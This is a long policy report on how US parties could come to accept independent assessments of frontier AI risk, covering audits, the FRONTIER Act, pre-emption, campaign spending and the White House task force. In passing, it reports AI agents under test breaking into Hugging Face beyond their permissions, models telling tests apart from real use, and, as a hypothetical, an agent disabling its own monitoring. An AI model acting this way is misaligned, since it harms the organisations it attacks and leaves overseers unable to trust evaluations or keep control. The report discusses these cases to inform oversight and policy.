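# Building Cross-Party Consensus on Independent Assessments of Frontier AI Risk

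## What an independent risk assessment is

An independent assessment of frontier AI risk is a judgement about how likely the most capable AI systems are to cause a given harm, and how bad that harm would be. Neither the companies under assessment nor any single political side can appoint or dismiss the assessors, or edit their work, at will. Legislatures want such assessments because they have to make law about a technology that few of their members can examine themselves. But many of the people who can examine it work for the companies that build it, own shares in them or depend on them for access. Parties that distrust each other also tend to distrust each other's experts.

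"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and those in development that may exceed them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the boundary at systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. Because that boundary moves, today's leading model will soon fall outside it, and questions about the next five years are largely about models that nobody has built yet. The definition includes unreleased systems because a company can suffer or cause harm by running a model internally, even if it never sells it.

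### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

In 2026, AI agents (AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little human prompting) broke into the systems of outside organisations. In July, for example, agents under test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the autumn, the heads of the major developers were calling for a slowdown and for regulation. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) treats these calls as a reason to act at once, since industries rarely lobby for their own regulation. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) is more guarded, because nobody yet knows how much oversight the companies would accept. It also reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, once put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four,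 a figure legislators have no means of checking.

The US government chose voluntary controls. In September, six chief executives signed an accord with President Trump that relied mainly on internal and external auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has since given developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors, but none of the three serious frontier AI bills in Congress has become law. The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither margin reaches the two-thirds needed to override a Republican president's veto. Any statute therefore needs support from both parties, which currently disagree about how large the risk is.

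### An invented example

Suppose a legislature wants an agreed answer, within six months, to this question: how likely is an AI agent acting without authorisation to cause a serious outage of an essential national service within five years? This example and its figures below are invented, but the deadline matches Baird's proposal that Congress set up a bipartisan commission on AI and give it six months for its initial report.

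The question is imprecise. "Serious" needs a threshold for the number of households and hours affected, and "essential" needs a list of services. "Without authorisation" is harder to define because it could cover two kinds of attack. If a criminal orders an agent to attack a power company and the agent obeys, the agent has done what its user asked, and most specialists would call this misuse. If an agent doing a routine job breaks into the power company because that helps it finish, nobody asked for the attack. Brundage and colleagues treat intentional misuse and unintended behaviour as separate categories of risk, and the legislature would have to decide whether it wants a single probability or one for each.

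### How an assessment differs from its neighbours

People use "assessment", "evaluation" and "audit" almost interchangeably, and Brundage and colleagues define "assessment" broadly as any effort to determine the properties of an AI system or company. A narrower definition is more helpful for the outage question, because work under these names produces quite different things.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, evaluators might tell an agent to book a flight and then check the booking. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), that earlier methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so they could miss a huge mistake along the way. For the outage question, evaluators might put an agent inside a replica of a grid operator's network and count how often it exceeds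 its permissions. That count is evidence about one model in one replica. The probability of a blackout also depends on how many agents are running, what access real operators give them and how fast engineers can restore supply. The count may also be too low, since the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year before.

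An audit checks whether a company's safety claims and practices are true and meet a stated standard. If a developer claims that it tests every model for hacking ability before release, an auditor reads the test records, interviews the staff and reports whether it did. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more auditing than exists today, concede that frontier AI has no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria to audit against. They also warn of an "expectations gap", where the public takes an audit to guarantee more than the auditor's mandate covered. A developer could pass an honest audit against a weak standard without the legislature learning much about blackouts.

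An incident investigation examines what happened in a single event and why. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, published one in August 2026 on the Hugging Face attack. Such an investigation can show that a certain failure is possible, which is very useful when many people in a discussion think it is science fiction, but it is poor evidence of how often that failure happens.

A policy recommendation is advice about what to do. Baird urges Congress to require independent reviewers inside AI developers right away, and the commission she proposes would also mostly make recommendations, covering the federal government's role, developers' duties, and which alliances to seek. A commission can legitimately do this, but if the same body also assesses the risk, legislators who strongly oppose its recommendations have a strong reason to attack its assessment.

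An assessment draws on evaluations, audits and investigations to reach a judgement about the risk itself. The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest to a working example for AI in general. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and it sets out what researchers know and don't know about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, without recommending specific policies. Bengio and colleagues wrote it to address what they call the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Both groups can use an assessment to judge how good the evidence is when they have to choose, though it cannot remove the dilemma.

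### Three levels of acceptance

A rival party can accept that an assessment's procedure was fair, that its findings are true, or that a policy based on them is right. These are separate levels of agreement, and an assessment can succeed even if its readers never accept the policy.

Suppose the assessors in the invented case put the probability of a serious outage at between 4 and 10 per cent. One legislator concludes that the state should license frontier models before release, and another that power companies should harden their networks while AI developers carry on as they are. Both can accept this estimate. They disagree about how bad a blackout would be compared with slower progress, who ought to pay, and how far to trust a regulator, and a panel of engineers cannot settle those questions for them. Congress is having a similar dispute over whether federal rules on AI should override state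 ones, and a perfect estimate of outage risk would not resolve it.

The policy fight continues after the assessment, but each side now has to defend its policy against the same estimate, and neither can still claim that the risk is imaginary or certain. A legislator who opposes licensing, for example, has to explain why a risk of up to 10 per cent is tolerable, or why hardening the grid would reduce it.

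Accepting an assessment at one level but not another can also cause problems. A legislator may believe a finding but still think somebody stacked the panel, and so give it no benefit of the doubt the next time it reports something unwelcome. People also reason backwards from policy to fact. Those who oppose the policies an assessment implies play up its uncertainties to damage its credibility. Scholars of environmental assessments described this habit long before the current debate about AI.

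### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Cash, Clark and colleagues also supplied the usual tests for whether expert work will influence decisions. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002) and the journal article *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) argue that information needs to be credible, relevant and legitimate at once. Information is credible if its users think it meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. It is relevant, or "salient" in the papers' terms, if it bears on the choices users face and arrives in time for them. It is legitimate if users think the process that produced it was unbiased and took account of their concerns.

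All three attributes depend on the audience. The same study can be credible to one party and worthless to another. Most legislators cannot check the technical work, so they judge it by who took part, which organisations stood behind it, and whether "interests" seem to have decided the result. Cash and colleagues also think that each attribute has a threshold, and that strength in two does not make up for falling below the threshold in the third. Their example of failed relevance is the Global Biodiversity Assessment, whose intended users, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, had little interest in the questions it answered. The early Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had taken great care over credibility, but participants from developing countries still objected that it had too few of their scientists and perspectives.

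The tests are awkward to use because raising one attribute can lower another. In AI, the clearest example is company experts. Engineers at a frontier developer know which tools its agents can reach in ordinary use, how often the monitoring catches a breach, and which safeguards the company tried and abandoned. Without them, the outage panel may make elementary mistakes. Including them would probably improve the technical work, but half the legislature would say that the panel's answer was written by people with a stake in it. Substitutes are also hard to find. Brundage and colleagues observe that many frontier AI experts hold equity in frontier AI companies, so a rule excluding all of them could leave too few qualified people.

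The *International AI Safety Report* limited companies to reviewing drafts. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are listed among its industry reviewers, and the writers adopted the comments they thought appropriate. This captures some of the companies' knowledge without giving them control of the text. It probably doesn't capture all of it, since a reviewer can correct a draft without volunteering what the draft left out. The report's legitimacy also depends on the audience. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, and the printed list of them includes China, India and the United Kingdom but not the United States. A senator who wanted to ignore the findings could easily use that list as a reason.

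Relevance and credibility can conflict too. If legislators help frame the outage question, they are more likely to get an answer they can use, but also more likely to be accused of steering the science. Some additions to the panel would improve the assessment on all these criteria. Grid operators, for example, would bring knowledge that AI researchers lack, keep the question tied to real equipment, and represent people whom an outage would harm.

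Cash and colleagues describe one arrangement that managed the balance fairly well. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state water managers chose the questions for a computer model of a shrinking aquifer, such as what a cap on pumping would do. Federal and university scientists built the model and kept their own peer review. Two local intermediaries, each answerable to more than one side, carried the work between the scientists and the people who had chosen the questions. In parts of Texas that lacked such links, local managers in the late 1990s were ready to limit pumping but had no model that would persuade their constituents.

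It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. The evidence consists of case studies, mostly about water, climate forecasts, farming and fisheries, and the researchers say they have found no formula for the balance. Farmers above an aquifer all want to know how much water is left, whereas a political party may be content for the size of a risk to stay unknown.

### What independence has to cover

Calling a body independent does not show that it is. Associated Press describes CAISSI, the US Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, as an independent division. In the same story, two former officials, speaking anonymously, say that under a new arrangement its staff report informally to a White House office. Some people defend the change because closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. They may be right about that, but the centre would become more relevant while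 losing legitimacy with the president's opponents.

Whether an assessment is independent depends on five things, the first of which is who can appoint and dismiss the assessor. Someone who can dismiss an assessor partway through can influence the findings without editing the report. CAISSI's director lost the job within days of getting it in April 2026, the successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in.

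An assessor's budget can be too small for the work. CAISSI, for example, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The source of the money can also compromise an assessor's independence. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor's fee should not depend on the result, but that this is not enough, because an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Other fields treat a client who supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees as a threat to its independence. AI auditors might struggle to stay under such a limit because there are so few frontier developers.

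Private evaluators are weakest today in their access to evidence. Developers can restrict what they see or stop using them altogether, and usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Even a panel investigating outages whose members had secure posts and their own budget would have to rely on the companies' public statements if the companies could refuse to share their incident logs.

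Control of the text means that the assessors decide the final wording. The *International AI Safety Report* gave its writers full discretion over its content. For audits, Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions. The principle is sound, but correcting a fact can also change a conclusion. A company might fairly want to correct the factual claim "This agent cannot disable its own monitoring", which might also be most of the conclusion.

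Finally, independent assessors need the right to publish. CAISSI stopped releasing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how an agent got into a control network would also show others how to do it. Assessors can publish a summary and give the full version to a few cleared legislators, provided that nobody under assessment can block both. In the invented case, the legislature would do well to set the publication date and the rule for secrets in the mandate itself, because once the findings are known, every party will know whether it wants the report published.

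## What the parties and companies disagree about

If the legislature in the outage example held an open debate, its members would argue about several different questions at once. One would deny that an AI agent could get into a grid control room. Another would accept a small chance of a blackout for the sake of faster medical research. Others would object that any delay helps China, or that state governments should handle the matter. A panel of experts could settle only whether an agent could get into the control room.

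### Four kinds of dispute

Most disputes about frontier AI concern facts, values, strategy or institutions. The factual disputes are about what AI systems can do and how soon they will do more. Disputes about values concern how much risk to accept for what benefit. The main strategic dispute is whether restraint by American developers would let China take the lead. The institutional disputes are about whether companies, states, Congress, the president or a new agency should decide.

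Asking each person in a dispute what they would have to learn to change their mind shows which kind of dispute it is. A senator who opposes licensing may say she would reconsider if an agent had broken into a working substation. Her objection is factual, and an assessment could answer it. If she would oppose licensing even then because she distrusts regulators or thinks progress is worth the danger, better evidence about agents won't change her mind.

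Many claims involve more than one kind of disagreement. "We can't slow down, because China would overtake us" rests partly on how far behind Chinese models are and how quickly developers catch up with each other, both of which assessors can estimate. It also rests on a guess about how the Chinese government would respond to American restraint, and AI experts have no special authority on that. An assessment can therefore inform the strategic dispute, but it leaves much of the dispute to politicians and diplomats.

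### The positions at their strongest

President Trump treats AI as a race. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), adding that the United States leads China "by a lot". The best argument for his view is that the most capable systems will bring military and economic power that is hard to take back. If American developers stop and Chinese ones don't, the danger remains, and Congress loses its influence over it. But the strength of this argument depends partly on the size of the American lead, which assessors could check. A country that is far ahead can delay for a few months with less risk than one whose rival is close behind.

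Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House until January, has influence mainly through his control over when the House votes. In September, 107 Democrats asked him to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, and no bill from the main bipartisan package had reached the House floor by then, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Johnson has been more willing to act on exports. Lau and colleagues report that he and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, both support adding limits on chip sales to the annual defence bill. This difference fits the view that the main danger is China catching up, though a Speaker can have many reasons for not scheduling a vote. People who want to win the race with China can still disagree about how to do it, since the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

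Some Republicans want Congress to do more about the companies at home. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has joined Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, on the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Liability should appeal to conservatives because it needs no new agency. A developer that expects to pay for a blackout has a reason to prevent one. But a lawsuit comes after the blackout, and the damage could exceed what the company can pay. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, has defended the states' right to regulate. In July 2025 she moved the amendment that stripped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's main budget bill.

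Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the main bipartisan bill. They want federal rules that bind the few largest developers and replace the corresponding state rules. Companies would get one standard, the public would get audits and incident reports, and start-ups would avoid most of the paperwork. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026), their co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, makes a more practical case, calling the bill an imperfect first step that could pass.

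Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, would go much further. Their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes banning the development or deployment of "artificial superintelligence" and pausing advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Sanders argues that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced systems. Casar adds that no other industry sets safety limits according to its own tolerance for risk. He also stresses that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hopes AI will lead to medical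 breakthroughs.

One difficulty with the ban is how broadly it defines "superintelligence". People generally use the word for systems well beyond human ability, but the bill would cover any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Depending on how a court read "broad range", this might include models already on sale. Crowell & Moring list further criteria, including the capacity to enter secured systems without authorisation, which OpenAI's agents arguably showed in July. An assessment could report which systems meet each criterion, but it could not settle whether these are the right criteria for a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, shares the worry behind the bill and praised its sponsors, but asked for "a more measured approach".

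The companies are also divided. The developers' chief executives who asked for a slower pace in the autumn have a reasonable argument for involving the government. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so a leader who thinks the pace is dangerous needs a rule that binds everyone. But these executives aren't necessarily allies of Sanders. According to Casar, some people in the industry object to a mandatory pause at home unless other countries agree to one too.

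Other technology leaders want light federal regulation and no slowdown. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have both funded a campaign network with that aim. The strongest argument on their side is that delay also does harm. If AI speeds up the search for a treatment, a year's pause makes patients wait a year longer for it, and no incident report will record the harm to them. How to weigh those patients against the people a catastrophe might hurt is a question of values, but the size of the benefit is a question of fact, and supporters of fast development should have to give evidence for it, just as those who warn of disaster do.

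Some researchers think talk of catastrophe is overblown. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call AI a "normal technology" that will change society over decades, as electricity did. On this view, a model's laboratory score is a poor guide to its effect on the world, because organisations are slow to give new tools control where mistakes are dangerous. That is a good reason to doubt forecasts of disaster based only on a test result. It is less reassuring about break-ins, since OpenAI's agents were able to attack Hugging Face without being given control of anything there. A sceptic could reply that a company that hosts AI models is far easier to break into than a substation with manual switches and engineers on call. The outage panel could test this claim by having agents attack a replica and timing how long operators take to restore supply.

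### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept limits on state AI laws before he persuaded Trahan. On 4 June 2026 the two released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors every six months to check that they followed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft would also have given CAISSI (then called CAISI) a basis in law and $100 million a year, ten times its present budget, for three years.

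In return, states would have lost the power for three years to regulate how developers build models. This is called "pre-emption", where a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject.

Obernolte and Trahan split up the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November.

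The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026) sets out duties that grow with the size of the developer. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and tell the government about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over the model. A company that over three years had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and have an outside auditor check its compliance every year.

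Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would have the heaviest duties. Each would have to retain an "independent verification organisation", a government-licensed private body with access to unredacted records at any time. It would have to judge whether the company's plan and safeguards were adequate, which is much closer to a risk assessment than a compliance audit is.

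The Act's standard of adequacy, however, mixes facts with values. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The verifier, a private firm of engineers, would therefore have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a chance of a long blackout. Sanders and Andreessen could look at the same estimates and disagree about whether the benefits outweighed the risk. It would be safer to have the verifier estimate the risks and benefits and to leave the trade-off to someone voters can remove.

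The definition of "catastrophic risk" would matter for the outage question too. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss, if the model materially contributed in one of several listed ways, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But much of the cost of a blackout is lost work and disrupted plans, which may not count as loss of property. An outage that left a million homes without power for two days might therefore fall outside the Act unless enough people were killed or seriously injured. If a legislature used this definition for its assessment, the assessors could accurately answer "very unlikely" about a different event from the one its members had in mind.

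If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing, and the company could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. This process should appeal to developers as well as their critics, since LawAI had complained that existing powers were not designed for frontier AI and gave companies no due process.

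Democrats may still hesitate over who would hold the power. The Secretary of Commerce, who works for the president, would appoint the new official who licenses the verifiers. Even with better evidence about AI systems, a Democrat who likes every rule in the Act could fairly doubt that this administration would apply them evenly, and Republicans might feel the same about the next one.

### Who should write the rules

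Pre-emption has drawn the most opposition of anything in the package. Trump declared in November 2025 that the country must have "one Federal Standard" rather than 50 state regimes, and followed this with an executive order a month later (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the June draft, argues that a patchwork of state laws would make America fall behind China (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). A simpler argument for pre-emption is that a model trained in California goes on sale in every state at once, so the strictest state can end up making policy for people who never voted there.

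The best reply to proposals to forbid state AI rules is that Congress has had years to act and hasn't. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that state lawmakers have been a backstop while Congress stalled. If the federal government forbids state rules and then enforces its own weakly, nobody is left to notice. Carson also co-founded one of the year's two big AI campaign networks.

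The split does not follow party lines. The Senate rejected the ten-year moratorium 99 to 1 (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), and a second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed. In June, 104 Democratic and 98 Republican state legislators, with one independent, asked Congress to remove pre-emption from the new draft (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). This is strong evidence that state legislators of both parties want to keep their powers, though that is perhaps to be expected.

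The FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban. States could no longer impose new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. They would keep their laws on how people and businesses use AI, protecting minors, and much else. The clause targets frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The June draft's freeze would have expired after three years, but the official summary of the Act gives no expiry date for its ban.

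After the election, Lau and colleagues relayed a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the Act and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to her changes. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also widen the rules on reporting incidents. Developers would have new duties to disclose any recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to create the next AI systems with little human involvement) and to have it audited.

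The change to pre-emption undoes the original bargain, in which Obernolte accepted audits and incident reports in exchange for a single national standard. If states may exceed the federal rules, a developer must follow both the federal law and whatever California adds. The two authors had less trouble agreeing on the safety measures. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing already have support from both large developers and safety advocates. So the members who have worked longest on a joint bill largely agree that outsiders should check the companies, but they may split over whether the federal government or the states set the rules.

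### Public worry and support for particular measures

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI will do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Crowell & Moring cite a result in which 56 per cent said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The two-thirds majority almost certainly includes many Republicans, but a national total doesn't show how the parties compare. Exit polls also exclude people who didn't vote.

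These figures don't show support for any particular bill. The second result combines AI and data centres, so it doesn't separate voters who are angry about electricity prices from those who fear that humans will lose control of AI. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Those measures may well slow the industry, but they don't require anyone to test whether an agent obeys its instructions.

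People with the same fear can want opposite policies. Someone who thinks advanced AI is very dangerous might support the Sanders and Casar ban, or might want America to build it first because China would be less careful. Senators who agree on one measure may also not agree on the next. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but none of the serious frontier AI bills has become law since.

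A more useful poll would name one measure, its main drawback and the body in charge, and would publish the answers by party. Pollsters could ask, for example, "Should a federal agency be able to delay a new AI model for six months if independent experts think it could cause a major blackout, even if Chinese companies release similar models first?" For half the sample, they could replace "a federal agency" with "a panel chosen equally by both parties". If Republican support were much higher with that wording, the legislature would learn that Republicans had objected to the agency rather than to the delay.

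### Company money in the election

Two campaign networks with money from the AI industry opposed each other in 2026. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic and Dario Amodei, supports stricter regulation and says it spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, which Andreessen and Brockman helped fund, wants light federal rules and spent at least $54 million. NDTV Profit found that 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and had said little about AI, so its record is less impressive than it looks.

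The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, lost it in June even though Public First spent more supporting him ($15 million) than Leading the Future spent opposing him ($8 million). The Intercept's analysis of federal filings puts the total for the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that analysis, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), only 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. The November result is therefore weak evidence of how much the networks' spending can affect elections.

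Individual donors gave on a larger scale and mostly to one party. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, both mainly to Republicans. These donations make it harder to get both parties to accept an assessment. A Democrat can dismiss an OpenAI engineer's low estimate because Brockman, the company's president, gave to Republican campaigns, and a Republican can dismiss a high estimate from Anthropic because its chief executive funded candidates who promised stricter rules. Neither donation shows that an estimate is wrong, but the outage panel should expect critics to raise both.

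### The new Congress and the veto

*Balance of power latest* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Democrats won on 3 November. From January, they will be able to hold hearings and choose which bills come to a vote, but most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Even if all 56 members on the Democratic side voted together, they would need four Republicans.

If Trump then vetoed the bill, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate with every member voting, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says he will be 'Mr Veto'*. On the reported seat counts, about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join Democrats. Congress has overridden only 112 of the 2,599 vetoes since 1789. Trump has vetoed 12 bills and resolutions, and Congress has overridden only his veto of the annual defence bill, so AI measures may have better prospects inside a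 law that both parties already need.

Trump expects to be "Mr Veto" for a while and then to make deals. The threat of a veto can change a bill before it reaches him. Trahan may be able to pass a version of her rewrite without Obernolte in a Democratic House, but a bill that lets states add stricter rules gives Trump an obvious reason to veto it. The Sanders and Casar ban would have even less chance of becoming law. An assessment that only Democrats believe would do little to win Trump's signature or the Republican votes needed to override his veto.

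### The disputes, sorted

| Dispute | Who holds what | Kind | What would move each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could an AI agent acting without authorisation cause a serious outage within five years? | Sanders fears a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Kapoor and Narayanan expect slow change and doubt forecasts of catastrophe. | Facts | Worried members: agents repeatedly failing against realistic replicas of grid networks, and fast recovery when they succeed. Sceptics: an agent getting into a real control system, or near misses in company logs. |
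| Do present models already count as "superintelligence"? | The Sanders and Casar definition might cover some of them. In ordinary usage the word means something well beyond them. | Facts, once Congress has fixed the definition | Test results for each criterion in the bill. |
| How much risk is acceptable for the benefits? | Sanders and Casar would pause until rules exist. Andreessen and Brockman back light regulation. Obernolte and Trahan would let a model run if its benefits outweigh its risks. | Values | No finding can settle it. Good estimates of both the harm and the benefits would make extreme positions harder to defend. |
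| Would slowing down hand the lead to China? | Trump says that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Sanders wants him to agree limits with President Xi. | Strategy | Trump's side: a large, durable American lead, or a workable way to verify a joint limit. Sanders's side: signs that China would use a pause to catch up. |
| Should federal law displace state AI laws? | Trump and Obernolte want one standard. Trahan's reported rewrite would let states be stricter. Many state legislators of both parties oppose pre-emption. | Institutions | Supporters: proof that developers can follow several state laws at little cost. Opponents: a federal regulator with a record of enforcing its rules. |
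| Who decides that a model is too dangerous to run? | The White House relies on voluntary controls and auditors. The FRONTIER Act would give the power to the Secretary of Commerce, and Sanders and Casar would give it to a new department. | Institutions | White House: companies breaking their voluntary commitments. Supporters of legal controls: auditors who publish bad news and companies that act on it. |
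| Should the law act before harm or after it? | Hawley and Murphy would make developers and operators liable for hacking. Obernolte and Trahan would require checks in advance. | Institutions, and partly facts | Supporters of liability: evidence that one incident could cost more than a developer can pay. Supporters of checks: evidence that audits miss the failures that lawsuits later expose. |

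## Choosing who commissions the assessment

Experts can help most with the first dispute in that table, over whether an AI agent could cause a serious outage within five years. Before they start, a sponsor has to set the question, pay for the work and receive the report. Many legislators will judge the assessment by its sponsor before they read it. If a Republican hears that a Democratic committee is studying the risk, or a Democrat hears that President Trump's task force is, each can guess the findings and may feel free to ignore them.

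An assessment's independence depends on how its sponsor handles appointments, funding, evidence and publication. Sponsors differ in these respects and in how soon they can deliver an assessment. No existing or proposed sponsor in the United States does well on all five.

### A president's task force

Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI", set up the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its three vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon research and engineering, and the federal personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The vice president and the defence secretary are also members.

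The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to produce a report (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027 and will go to Trump and his chief of staff.

At the same meeting, the task force commissioned a separate report on AI risk from PCAST, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. PCAST will study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those with both civilian and military uses), and "model control and accountability". The outage question falls under the first and third. Neither PCAST nor the task force appears to have published its findings by early December.

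A president has advantages as a sponsor. He can start within days, and the intelligence director can see classified reports of attacks on power grids that no university panel would get. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the task force has no statutory authority. Some of its leaders, however, have powers of their own. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can order companies to answer written questions without accusing them of breaking the law. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is also building a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. Those warnings would be excellent evidence for an outage panel.

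NDTV reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, in line with Trump's view that regulation would slow America in its race with China. Clayton expects ways of governing AI to develop through dialogue, and cites the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve. Someone who holds this view can still want an honest estimate of the risk, since a government that relies on voluntary controls needs to know where they might fail. But the task force's report is also supposed to cover the potential consequences of excessive regulation, which puts the estimate of the danger and the argument against acting on it in the same document.

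Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, told CNN that the task force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as a public-relations exercise. Both complaints are about using a task force instead of a law, which would not be a reason to reject PCAST's findings. PCAST's membership gives Democrats a better reason to reject them.

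According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), Trump re-established PCAST "to spearhead American innovation and competitiveness". In March 2026 he appointed the first 13 of up to 24 members, and the White House said more would follow. Only one of the 13, the physicist John Martinis, was a university scientist, according to Taylor's *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026). In Trump's first term, 8 of PCAST's 15 members came from universities. The co-chairs are David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's AI czar, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. Sacks said the council would make recommendations to ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI.

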